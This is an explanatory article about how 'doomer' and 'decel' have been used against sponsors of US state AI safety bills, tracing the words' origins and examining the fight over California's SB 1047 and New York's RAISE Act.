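# The "doomer" label in political campaigns against AI bills and their sponsors

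## The words, the bills and the groups involved

"Doomer" is a derogatory name for someone said to expect disaster. In debates about artificial intelligence, it means someone said to think that AI will probably destroy humanity. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States have used the word against state legislators who sponsor AI safety bills and advocacy groups that support those bills.

One documented use of the label comes from a congressional race in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for the US House, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Josh Vlasto works for a super PAC that opposes such state laws. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates.) In January 2026 Vlasto issued a statement that was mostly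 about Bores's former job at the data company Palantir, but in one sentence he accused Bores of pushing legislation "to appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters", according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*.

Vlasto said that some unnamed supporters of Bores are doomers driven by ideology, and that Bores legislated to please them. Someone could accept the first claim and still reject the second, since politicians attract all sorts of supporters. Vlasto did not literally call Bores a doomer, but a voter skimming the statement would probably come away with the cruder idea that Bores belongs with the people who think the world is ending. Whether any of this is true depends on what "doomer" means, and people use it to mean quite different things.

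### The vocabulary

"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is a derogatory name for anyone said to want slower technological progress. People often use it alongside "doomer", which refers to what someone expects to happen rather than what they want. A union official who wants AI to arrive slowly because of jobs may never have thought about human extinction, and a person who expects extinction may think that nobody can slow the technology down.

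Both insults are popular among supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that became prominent in 2023 and favors unrestricted technological progress, especially in AI. Its supporters generally consider the danger of an AI catastrophe negligible, and argue that if it were real, competing companies in a free market would handle it better than a government. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism (EA), which uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Some EA donors fund work on AI risk, which is how "EA" came to be used alongside "doomer" in political attacks, although the movement also funds causes such as malaria prevention.

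P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Two people's figures may not be comparable, because they can differ on which outcomes count, over what period, and whether the estimate assumes that somebody builds an AI as capable as a human. Estimates vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts his above 95%. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has put his at zero. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI leads to human extinction, or to a similarly severe and permanent loss of control, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

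The median researcher in that survey is not a doomer under the definition above, which includes the word "probably". A speaker can use a lower threshold, since somebody who sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction is worried about AI. But the speaker should then state the threshold, because a low enough one would include a large part of the field.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse. Catastrophic harm is casualties or damage above a threshold that legislators write into a bill, and that threshold is far below extinction. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, used the term "critical harm", while later bills used "catastrophic risk". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. An AI system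 that helped someone black out a city's hospitals could cross that threshold without threatening humanity's survival. A legislator can therefore write a bill about catastrophic risk without holding any view on existential risk, and a reader who confuses the two will mistake every such bill for the work of doomers.

### Three things the label can mean

The belief sense is the dictionary one, as in "She thinks AI is probably going to kill us all." One can test such a claim against what the person has said and written about AI risk, including any stated P(doom), testimony, interviews and open letters she signed. Statements from before the bill are better evidence, because a political fight gives her reasons to play her fears up or down. An estimate well under one half counts against the claim. So does a long record of public worry about cyberattacks and bioweapons but never extinction, though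 less decisively. If she has said nothing about AI risk, that doesn't settle the question either way.

In the affiliation sense, the speaker claims that someone belongs to, or takes money from, a movement that expects AI catastrophe, as in "Her bill came from a group that effective altruists pay for." The evidence for this kind of claim is different, and includes campaign finance filings, grants, payrolls, memberships and drafts of the bill. Affiliation also comes in degrees, since one endorsement is a much weaker tie than a salary. Even a true claim of affiliation doesn't show that the person shares the movement's beliefs. A senator who wants a law against AI-assisted weapons may take drafting help from people who fear extinction because they know how to write one.

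The position sense of "doomer" has the least content. In this sense, "She sponsored the AI safety bill, so she's a doomer" means only that she supports regulation, which the list of sponsors proves. The label is automatically true of a bill's author, but the listener hears a claim about the author's beliefs when the speaker has evidence only of the author's position. Applied consistently, this sense would also make OpenAI a doomer company because it expressed support for New York's act, even though its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main funders of Vlasto's super PAC.

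A person's position on SB 1047 doesn't necessarily show whether they expect AI to end humanity. Scott Kohler, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024) that the bill's supporters and opponents were divided over whether the most advanced models may pose catastrophic risk, whether the federal government would act in time, and whether regulating misuse would work better. Someone could side with the bill on all three questions without having any opinion about the end of humanity. Kohler also reported that some advocates thought the final text was too weak, so someone very pessimistic about AI could have been unhappy with it.

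Vlasto's sentence mixes two senses of the label, describing Bores by his affiliation and, on the natural reading, his supporters by their beliefs. Checking the claim would require the supporters' names, their stated views, and some evidence that Bores acted for their sake rather than for his own reasons. Vlasto named none of the supporters in the statement that City & State published.

### The bills

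Three state bills come up repeatedly in these attacks. All three concern frontier models, the most capable AI models, which legislators usually define by how much computation a developer uses to train them.

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047, the most demanding of the three. According to Kohler, it would have required developers to take "reasonable care" against causing or enabling a critical harm, to write and follow a safety protocol, to keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and to hire an outside auditor every year. A main complaint from Google, Meta and OpenAI was that it regulated how models were developed, before anyone had misused them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) describes the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies" to prevent catastrophic harm and setting up a state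 Board of Frontier Models.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Government Technology summarized it as a set of safety disclosure requirements and whistleblower protections. The law mainly requires companies to publish how they handle catastrophic risk.

New York followed the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it to sit closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). By the time Vlasto spoke, negotiators had already agreed to drop the part of the bill that could have kept a model off the market, a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Some differences from California remained. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours,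 against 15 days under SB 53, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers the act, but unlike California's law it has no whistleblower protections. The heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Bill | Sponsor in the legislature | What it required | Fate |
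|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Sen. Scott Wiener | Developers of the largest models take precautions against critical harms and keep the ability to shut a model down | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Sen. Scott Wiener | Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk; whistleblowers get protection | Signed September 29, 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Assembly Member Alex Bores, Sen. Andrew Gounardes | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework; frontier developers report serious incidents | Signed December 19, 2025; amended version signed March 27, 2026; in force from January 1, 2027 |

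Hochul first signed New York's AI safety bill a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Opponents of state bills want preemption from Congress, meaning a federal law that overrides or forbids state law on the same subject. The AI industry sought a moratorium on state AI regulation and failed twice in Congress, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. These failures are part of the reason the argument moved into elections.

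### The groups

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, is a principal backer of the campaign against state AI laws. Its main vehicle is Leading the Future, a super PAC network that also takes money from Brockman and from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. The network had raised more than $125 million by February 2026, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). Vlasto, one of its leaders, earlier advised Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the network, told NOTUS that it wants "a clear, consistent national framework", which in practice means one set of federal rules in place of laws like New York's.

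Leading the Future works through affiliates. Think Big spends in Democratic primaries, including the one Bores entered, and a sister committee, American Mission, focuses on Republicans. Build American AI, the network's nonprofit advocacy arm, campaigns for a national AI policy.

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action as a counterweight to the other network. The group supports state AI laws and opposes federal efforts to freeze them without adequate federal safeguards. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the group $40 million in 2026. AI money therefore funds both networks, and voters cannot tell which side a candidate is on from an AI company's donation alone.

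The legislature passed Bores's RAISE Act in June 2025. Leading the Future later targeted him over the act, and Jobs and Democracy PAC, an affiliate of Public First Action, then spent money in support of him in the 2026 race. Because this support came after the bill and in response to it, it is poor evidence of why Bores wrote the bill and does not prove Vlasto's charge.

Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund are advocacy groups that worked on the bills directly. Encode began as a youth organization called Encode Justice, and the Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit. Both co-sponsored SB 1047, which in California means that they formally put their names to a bill that a legislator carries. When Newsom vetoed the bill, they and Economic Security California Action, a group that works on economic policy, signed a joint statement,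 *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

The literal use of "doomer" is easiest to defend for the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, put his P(doom) above 80% in 2023. An opponent of SB 1047 could accurately call Hendrycks a doomer in the belief sense. On the same facts, the word would fit Wiener only by affiliation or position. Whether it fit him in the belief sense would depend on what he himself had said about AI.

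## How "doomer" and "decel" entered AI debate, from forums to venture capital

"Doomer" was an ordinary word on certain internet forums for years before anyone applied it to AI, and some people used it to describe themselves. In March 2008, Patrick White of The Globe and Mail reported on "peaknik" forums, where members discussed when oil extraction would stop and how society would then collapse. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, ran a website that encouraged readers to modify their homes, eat lower on the food chain and consider not having children. In his survival advice, Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger, told fellow doomers to keep a positive attitude.

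In September 2018 a cartoon of a "doomer" appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board where users were making drawings that mocked various groups, with names modeled on "boomer". The doomer was a man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had "simply stopped trying". He might despair about the climate, oil or opioid addiction. The cartoon made "doomer" a mocking word for this mood. A year later the word reached a general audience through arguments over a New Yorker essay by Jonathan Franzen, who thought it was too late to avert a climate catastrophe.

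"P(doom)" originated separately on LessWrong, the forum of the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear reasoning. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the forum grew out of a blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky started with the economist Robin Hanson, and it became a gathering place for people worried about AI. A programmer named Tim Tyler used the expression in a comment there on May 25, 2009, apparently the earliest use anyone has found. "P" is the usual notation for probability, so the expression refers to how likely doom is, whereas the cartoon conveyed a mood. Journalists took up the expression in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly about AI.

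### Effective accelerationism and the word "decel"

A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in May 2022, in a tweet he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", The New Atlantis reported. That July, he and another founder, known as bayeslord, published a fuller statement of the philosophy, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

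Their argument starts from the claim that physics favors arrangements of matter that capture more energy, with life and intelligence as examples. They count capitalism as a form of intelligence too, because it moves resources toward whatever is useful to civilization. They argue that markets adapt by trying many things at once, whereas a government steering from the top has to suppress some of that variety and can't know enough about a complex system to manage it well. They conclude that the best policy for a new technology is to let the free market find uses for it, which they call "much better than fear-mongering".

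Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't show that people should want the outcomes it makes more likely. The founders wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", so they would accept a future in which intelligence continues in machines instead of humans. Someone who feels some allegiance to humans could accept every claim about energy and markets and still prefer to go slower.

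*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* uses neither "doomer" nor "decel". In it, e/acc's founders called their opponents "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking.) The phrase already criticized opponents both for wanting to slow AI down and for fearing AGI.

The founders were using shorter terms by March 2023, when they held a live audio discussion on Twitter with Marc Andreessen. A rough transcript survives as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Verdon began to complain that there was "so much doomer", then broke off to explain that "we call it 'decel psyop'", a psyop being a campaign of psychological manipulation. He worried about clever friends who had become "doomerpilled" by reading too much LessWrong or Yudkowsky. Nobody seems to have established who first called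 an AI pessimist a doomer, but by then Verdon was clearly applying slang from the world of the 4chan cartoon to targets from LessWrong. He also used "doomer" for a mood unrelated to AI, the nihilism that physicists can fall into when they think about the heat death of the universe, and said he had overcome it himself.

"Decel" names a policy preference, but Verdon attached a motive to it, saying that decels "want top down control". He reasoned that going fast means tolerating a lot of variety, including failures, while controlling a system means removing variety, which slows everything down. He concluded that deceleration and the pursuit of control "are the same goal". That doesn't follow, because even if everyone who wants control must slow things down, plenty of people might want to slow things down for some other reason. For example, an engineer who asks for another month to check whether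 a model helps people make nerve gas may have no wish to run the AI industry.

Later in the discussion somebody asked what the decels were proposing. The answers included regulating the chips used for AI and requiring licenses to train models. By this usage, anyone who wants a rule that might delay a developer is a decel. Someone accused of being a doomer can at least answer with a P(doom), but someone accused of being a decel has no comparable figure. If she did propose a rule, she can only argue about whether it would slow anything down and whether that would be bad.

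Two public statements that spring showed that fearing AI and wanting to slow it down do not always go together. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signers were literally decels, at least about the largest models. One of them was Elon Musk, whom Verdon had praised that same month as a man who "wants to accelerate to the stars". In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety about the "risk of extinction from AI", but they went on building the technology.

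Investors began to adopt e/acc's name and vocabulary. The New Atlantis reported that Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, were among the tech figures drawn to the movement, some of whom added "e/acc" to their online profiles. By then "decel" had broadened beyond AI safety to mean a general attitude of passivity and excessive caution, and the typical "decel" was a comfortable employee at a large technology company. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Joe Lonsdale, who also gave money to Leading the Future, introduced Verdon to his podcast audience as the founder of a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements".

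### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen says neither "doomer" nor "decel" in the March 2023 transcript. He compared AI safety theorists to Lenin, who spent decades writing articles that hardly anyone read until the German government found him useful. He took the theorists' political prospects seriously, and three months later he published "Why AI Will Save the World" for a wider audience. He told the Stratechery podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

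In that essay, Andreessen (2023) argued that software and robots would not come to life and decide to kill humanity, because AI is a machine that people own and control and has no desires of its own. He called the fear of AI a moral panic and used an economic theory of regulation to explain who was spreading it. In that theory, Baptists supported the prohibition of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal liquor. In his version, the "Baptists" sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the "bootleggers" are chief executives who would profit from rules that kept out start-ups and open-source competitors.

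The theory has some merit, because established companies do sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The New Atlantis reported that some observers suspected OpenAI and other large laboratories of this when they asked for regulation. But Andreessen's account treats every supporter of regulation as either self-interested or sincere but mistaken, and omits the possibility that some are sincere and right. Whether any are depends on how dangerous AI is, which can't be settled by examining anyone's motives.

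Andreessen used "doomer" in this essay, but not "decel". He described a profession of AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers who are "paid to be doomers". This is an early form of the affiliation sense, and it also broadened the word, because many AI ethicists work on bias, surveillance and labor conditions, and some of them regard talk of human extinction as a distraction. Andreessen's description would include Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI's social harms who has harshly criticized both e/acc and the people who worry about extinction.

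The second essay was broader and less personal. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen (2023) wrote that his enemies were bad ideas and not bad people, and he named no individual opponents. His list of bad ideas began with "existential risk" and included sustainability, tech ethics, the precautionary principle and risk management. VentureBeat drew attention to two others, ESG (environmental, social and governance standards in investing) and "trust and safety", the usual name for the departments that handle abuse on internet platforms. The manifesto lists "deceleration" as one of the enemies but does not use the words "doomer" or "decel". Andreessen also wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and he described deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder. At the end he recommended a list of people to read, including the accounts of Beff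 Jezos and bayeslord.

He used one of the two insults in June and neither in October, so his published record is more mixed than his reputation as the movement's financier suggests. The manifesto listed existential risk alongside corporate social policy and content moderation, which invited readers to treat them all as parts of one campaign against technology. Readers who accept that have little reason to ask what a given opponent believes about extinction.

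### The OpenAI board crisis

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Few outsiders knew what had happened. Within days The Economist was describing a split between "doomers", who want stricter rules because they think AI could destroy humanity, and "boomers", who play down that fear and stress the benefits. Molly White wrote in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that the phrase "effective accelerationism" began to enter the mainstream with the rifts at OpenAI.

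The frame had some basis. OpenAI's governing board belonged to a nonprofit whose mission was to make AI benefit humanity, and some of the directors who removed Altman had ties to effective altruism. But the board's public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, a complaint any board might make about any chief executive. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of that week, said he had asked about the reasons before taking the job and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Shear worries about AI himself and has put his P(doom) somewhere between 5% and 50%, so he had no obvious reason to hide a safety dispute if he had found one.

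The press kept describing two camps anyway. In December CNBC ran a feature on "techno-optimists and doomsdayers", and Language Log's *Effective X* quoted a Business Insider passage saying that e/acc had Silicon Valley "split over how artificial intelligence should be regulated". The subject had changed from the management of one company to government policy. That month Gina Raimondo, the US secretary of commerce, warned a defense conference against the "move fast and break things" attitude, which she associated with "effective acceleration", vocabulary that had come from a few anonymous Twitter accounts about a year and a half earlier.

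Dividing the AI debate into doomers and accelerationists leaves little room for most of the positions people hold. A researcher who thinks extinction is unlikely but wants companies to report serious accidents fits neither group, but a reporter who divides the debate this way will probably put her with the doomers because she wants a rule. Opponents of California's SB 1047 could rely on the same habit when they called Senator Scott Wiener a doomer in 2024.

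### People who call themselves doomers

Critics of e/acc often describe "decel" and "doomer" simply as ways to dismiss people, though some people concerned about AI call themselves doomers. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, for example, complains that anyone who questions the movement gets called a "decel" or a "doomer", which is a fair account of how e/acc's supporters talk.

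Liron Shapira hosts an online show called Doom Debates. In August 2025 he published a conversation with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, under the title "VITALIK vs. AI DOOMER". Shapira cast himself as the doomer and Buterin as his opponent, even though Buterin has given a P(doom) of 12%, far above Andreessen's zero. Shapira was evidently using the word for a belief much stronger than concern, which is close to the dictionary sense.

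The word can also be accurate when somebody else applies it. A podcast episode with Verdon and Connor Leahy, an AI researcher, was titled "Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer". Leahy has put his P(doom) at 90% or more, so "doomer" would not mislead listeners about his views, though he might prefer another word.

Other people in the field reject the label. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-author of one of the early papers on AI safety, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in July 2025 that he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer. Two months later he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. That figure falls short of what "doomer" ordinarily means, though his critics could reply that a one-in-four chance of disaster would be considered very gloomy in any other industry.

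P(doom) has critics even among people who take AI risk seriously. Isaac King argued on LessWrong in January 2024 that people should stop talking about P(doom) because the term is too ambiguous. Some observers think quoting a figure mostly signals membership of a group that has thought hard about AI. If so, a legislator who answers "What's your P(doom)?" may sound like a member of that group, however low her answer is.

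Some people therefore use "doomer" as an insult and others use it as a description, much as people did on the peak-oil forums. "Decel" appears to have no similar history of people sincerely adopting it for themselves. A campaigner who calls a politician a doomer can cite Shapira to argue that the word is merely descriptive, but that defense works only if the politician believes roughly what Shapira believes.

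## Scott Wiener and the fight over SB 1047

When Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, he thought people might start yelling at him, but he told Semafor that month that they hadn't and that he was getting a lot of positive feedback (Albergotti, 2024, *The brewing storm over California's AI bill*). The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. Serious opposition began in the summer, and some opponents started using "doomer" for the research center that had helped Wiener with the bill, the center's donors, and the thinking behind the bill. Even the writers who used the word most freely stopped just short of calling Wiener a doomer.

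### June and July: the co-sponsor becomes a target

In late June, Andreessen Horowitz published an open letter against the bill, and Y Combinator also campaigned against it. Andreessen Horowitz objected to the bill's effects, warning that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development", meaning the release of models that anyone can download and modify (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

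The early posts on social media were more personal. When someone circulated a list of organizations with ties to effective altruism that supported SB 1047, Garry Tan of Y Combinator replied, "EA just doing EA things." Tan was linking the groups to effective altruism, and he did not use the word "doomer" or mention Wiener. He raised no objection to the bill, so his reply could persuade only readers who already distrusted effective altruists. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted "Pause AI … legislation", a joke about the 2023 letter that had asked laboratories to pause. The joke associated SB 1047, which contained no pause, with people who had wanted one.

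Goldman wrote in mid-July that the debate might look at first glance like a clash between accelerationists and "doomers", whom she described as pessimists pushing for guardrails against an existential risk. She said this picture hid serious disagreements, such as whether regulation would entrench the largest companies. Her description of doomers combines a belief about risk with support for guardrails, and people often held one without the other that summer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, had said in June that the kind of regulation in SB 1047 was coming too early.

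On July 19, Pirate Wires (2024), an online publication about technology and politics, argued that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety could profit from the audits SB 1047 would require. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools. The article doesn't use "doomer", but much of the material in later attacks came from it. It reported that the center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the main funder associated with effective altruism, and believed AI posed a risk of human extinction. It also claimed that the center's lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name".

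Nathan Calvin, the lobbying arm's senior policy counsel, had described the work differently in May, saying that his group gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Pirate Wires quoted his statement in full. It later clarified that Wiener had first contacted the center about AI regulation, that the center had then set up the lobbying arm, and that Wiener had asked the new group to co-sponsor his bill.

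People worried about AI had probably influenced him before that, though. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047, said the author's former girlfriend had once explained AI risk to Wiener at his office and later heard he had taken it to heart. The blog also cited a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco. An opponent could fairly say that Wiener had listened to people who feared AI, but these accounts don't show that he shared their estimate of the danger or did what they told him.

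Gray Swan (2024) answered on July 25 that it had no position on SB 1047 and would not design products to satisfy the bill's audits. Hendrycks then announced that he would give up his stake in the company. This was a reasonable answer to the charge of profiteering, but it didn't address whether he was a doomer, since someone who expects extinction would presumably want the bill even if it cost him money. Pirate Wires had portrayed Hendrycks as both a "Baptist" and a "bootlegger", the terms Marc Andreessen used in a 2023 essay for true believers in regulation and people who stand to profit from it.

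### Opponents who argued from the text

Andreessen's own firm made no such accusation in its August 2 letter to Wiener (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The firm called his goal of protecting Californians laudable but objected to his calling it a fearmonger. It listed seven flaws in the bill, all about its drafting or effects. For example, Wiener had said that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The firm replied that the bill set no minimum cost for modified copies of those models, so a start-up that adapted one could fall under the law. It also complained that developers would have to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, when nobody could say exactly what those risks were. And it argued that existing laws already punished people who built bioweapons or carried out large cyberattacks.

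Many business groups made similar arguments. The National Venture Capital Association's letter, NVCA (2024), and the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* contain nearly identical passages predicting that the bill would have "severe unintended consequences". The opponents were evidently sharing drafts. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill. It agreed that efforts to promote AI safety were critical but objected to the bill's liability rules and "kill switches".

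Arguments about a bill's text can still misstate it. Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz had said developers would need to prove that nobody could use their models for the dangerous purposes named in the bill. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty. Readers could catch this mistake by checking the clause, but they can't refute the label "doomer" that way.

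Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom admirers call the "godmother of AI", published an op-ed in Fortune in early August. She called SB 1047 "well-meaning", predicted that it would harm smaller developers and academic researchers, and offered to help Wiener revise it. The passages that Albergotti and others quoted contain neither the word "doomer" nor the idea. Supporters of the bill made another argument from affiliation, this time against an opponent, when they complained that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up.

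The idea does appear in a letter that Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, sent Wiener on August 7. She wrote that the bill "seems heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination, according to text released by House Science Committee Democrats. Lofgren was describing the bill's priorities, not Wiener's beliefs or donors. She was right that SB 1047 left out misinformation and discrimination, which other California bills addressed that year. Her use of "existential" is harder to defend, because the "critical harms" the bill covered could fall far short of extinction.

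Lofgren and seven other members of Congress repeated the complaint when they asked Newsom for a veto in mid-August. The Nation (2024) disputed the Democrats' separate claim that companies would have to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. The bill only told them to "consider" such guidance. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, whose House seat Wiener hoped to win one day, also opposed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Her phrase implies that the bill's supporters had been misled, but does not specify by whom or about what.

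OpenAI came out against the bill on August 21. According to Brice, the company argued that Congress should regulate AI and that companies would leave California if SB 1047 passed. OpenAI could not easily mock anyone for worrying about extinction, because Sam Altman had signed the 2023 statement on that risk.

### The August op-eds and newsletters

Several writers cited these critics as evidence that SB 1047 had lost respectable support, and added a charge the critics had not made. For example, *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason before the Assembly voted, quotes Li and mentions Lofgren, then traces the bill to an AI safety movement "driven by the doomsday prediction" that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. It names three of the movement's donors: Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange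 FTX; Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz; and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

Reason attributed the belief to the movement without using the word "doomer", and connected the bill to the movement through the Center for AI Safety's funding. Wiener appeared in the piece mainly as a politician surprised by the backlash, though its closing warning about "California radicals" presumably included him. In the headline, Reason called the bill a "Doomsday-Driven AI Bill" without explaining these connections, so readers had to read the article to learn whose prediction of doom was behind it.

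Funding was a poor predictor of who supported SB 1047. Tallinn had founded the Future of Life Institute and also provided Anthropic's initial funding, but the two organizations were on opposite sides. In July, Anthropic asked for changes that would weaken the bill. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called it "incongruous" to put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe at 10% to 25% and then argue that companies should face only fines, and only after a catastrophe had happened.

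In mid-August Wiener amended the bill, partly to meet Anthropic's objections. The amendments replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one, and required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance". Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but many other opponents remained opposed.

*The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in the newsletter From the New World, conceded that the changes had improved the bill but accused Wiener of delaying them until August to manipulate the news coverage. It quoted Lofgren's statement that there was "little evidentiary basis for the bill" and claimed she had implied that the bill served the concerns of "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believed in human extinction and paid the salaries of the Center for AI Safety. But the passage from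 Lofgren discusses evidence, open-source software and the division of work between state and federal government, and doesn't mention donors.

From the New World called the donors "Doomers" for their beliefs and the center "Doomer-backed" for its ties to them. It then extended the label to SB 1047 itself, calling the bill "a microcosm of Doomer influence". In its account, Wiener was the donors' instrument, promoting a bill that served them, whatever he himself thought of AI. The newsletter had a point about one amendment. The center had advertised that a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, had been eliminated, but the final bill still created a Board of Frontier Models.

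The newsletter also used the label to explain its opponents' conduct. It suggested that doomers were willing to use tactics that would ruin their reputation because they thought they had little time left, either because doomsday was near or because public opinion was turning against them. It offered no evidence that the people who negotiated the amendments expected the world to end soon, and the explanation about public opinion would apply to any campaign that thinks it is running out of time.

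The most developed version of the charge came from Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which Pirate Wires published after Pelosi's statement, Ball objected to the bill's liability rules and their likely effect on open-source AI. He also wanted to explain why Wiener persisted when so many people in technology opposed him.

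Ball wrote that when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, almost all the groups working on AI policy were "led by doomers", most of them drawn from and funded by the effective altruist community. He was using "doomer" to describe a belief, and adding a claim about affiliation. The label was accurate for Hendrycks, given his P(doom), but Ball gave no estimates for the leaders of the other groups he named. He also saw "the mark of doomer thought" in President Biden's executive order on AI, because it required companies to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, though someone could support that rule without being a doomer, for example to keep track of cyberweapons.

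The first of two reasons Ball gave for Wiener's persistence was the influence of effective altruists, who had worked with Wiener on housing for years. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more homebuilding, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, the sponsor of one of Wiener's housing laws. Ball therefore found it "not surprising" that Wiener shared effective altruists' stance on AI. The inference is weak, because a senator who wanted more housing would have had those allies whatever he thought of AI, and the $500,000 went to a nonprofit that already agreed with him.

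The second reason was ambition. In Ball's account, Wiener and his colleagues believed that Congress would never act and that California therefore had to regulate technology for the whole country. That belief would explain SB 1047 even if Wiener had never thought about extinction. Toward the end of the op-ed, Ball wrote that "both Wiener and the doomers are unreliable narrators", which links Wiener to the doomers but doesn't count him as one. People posting on social media may well have been blunter, but all three pieces stopped short of calling the senator a doomer, a distinction that a hurried reader could easily miss.

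### The veto

The legislature passed the final bill by 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. By then Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve. The message does not use the words "doomer" or "existential". Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and the computation used to train them, when a smaller, specialized model could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company was using a system in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

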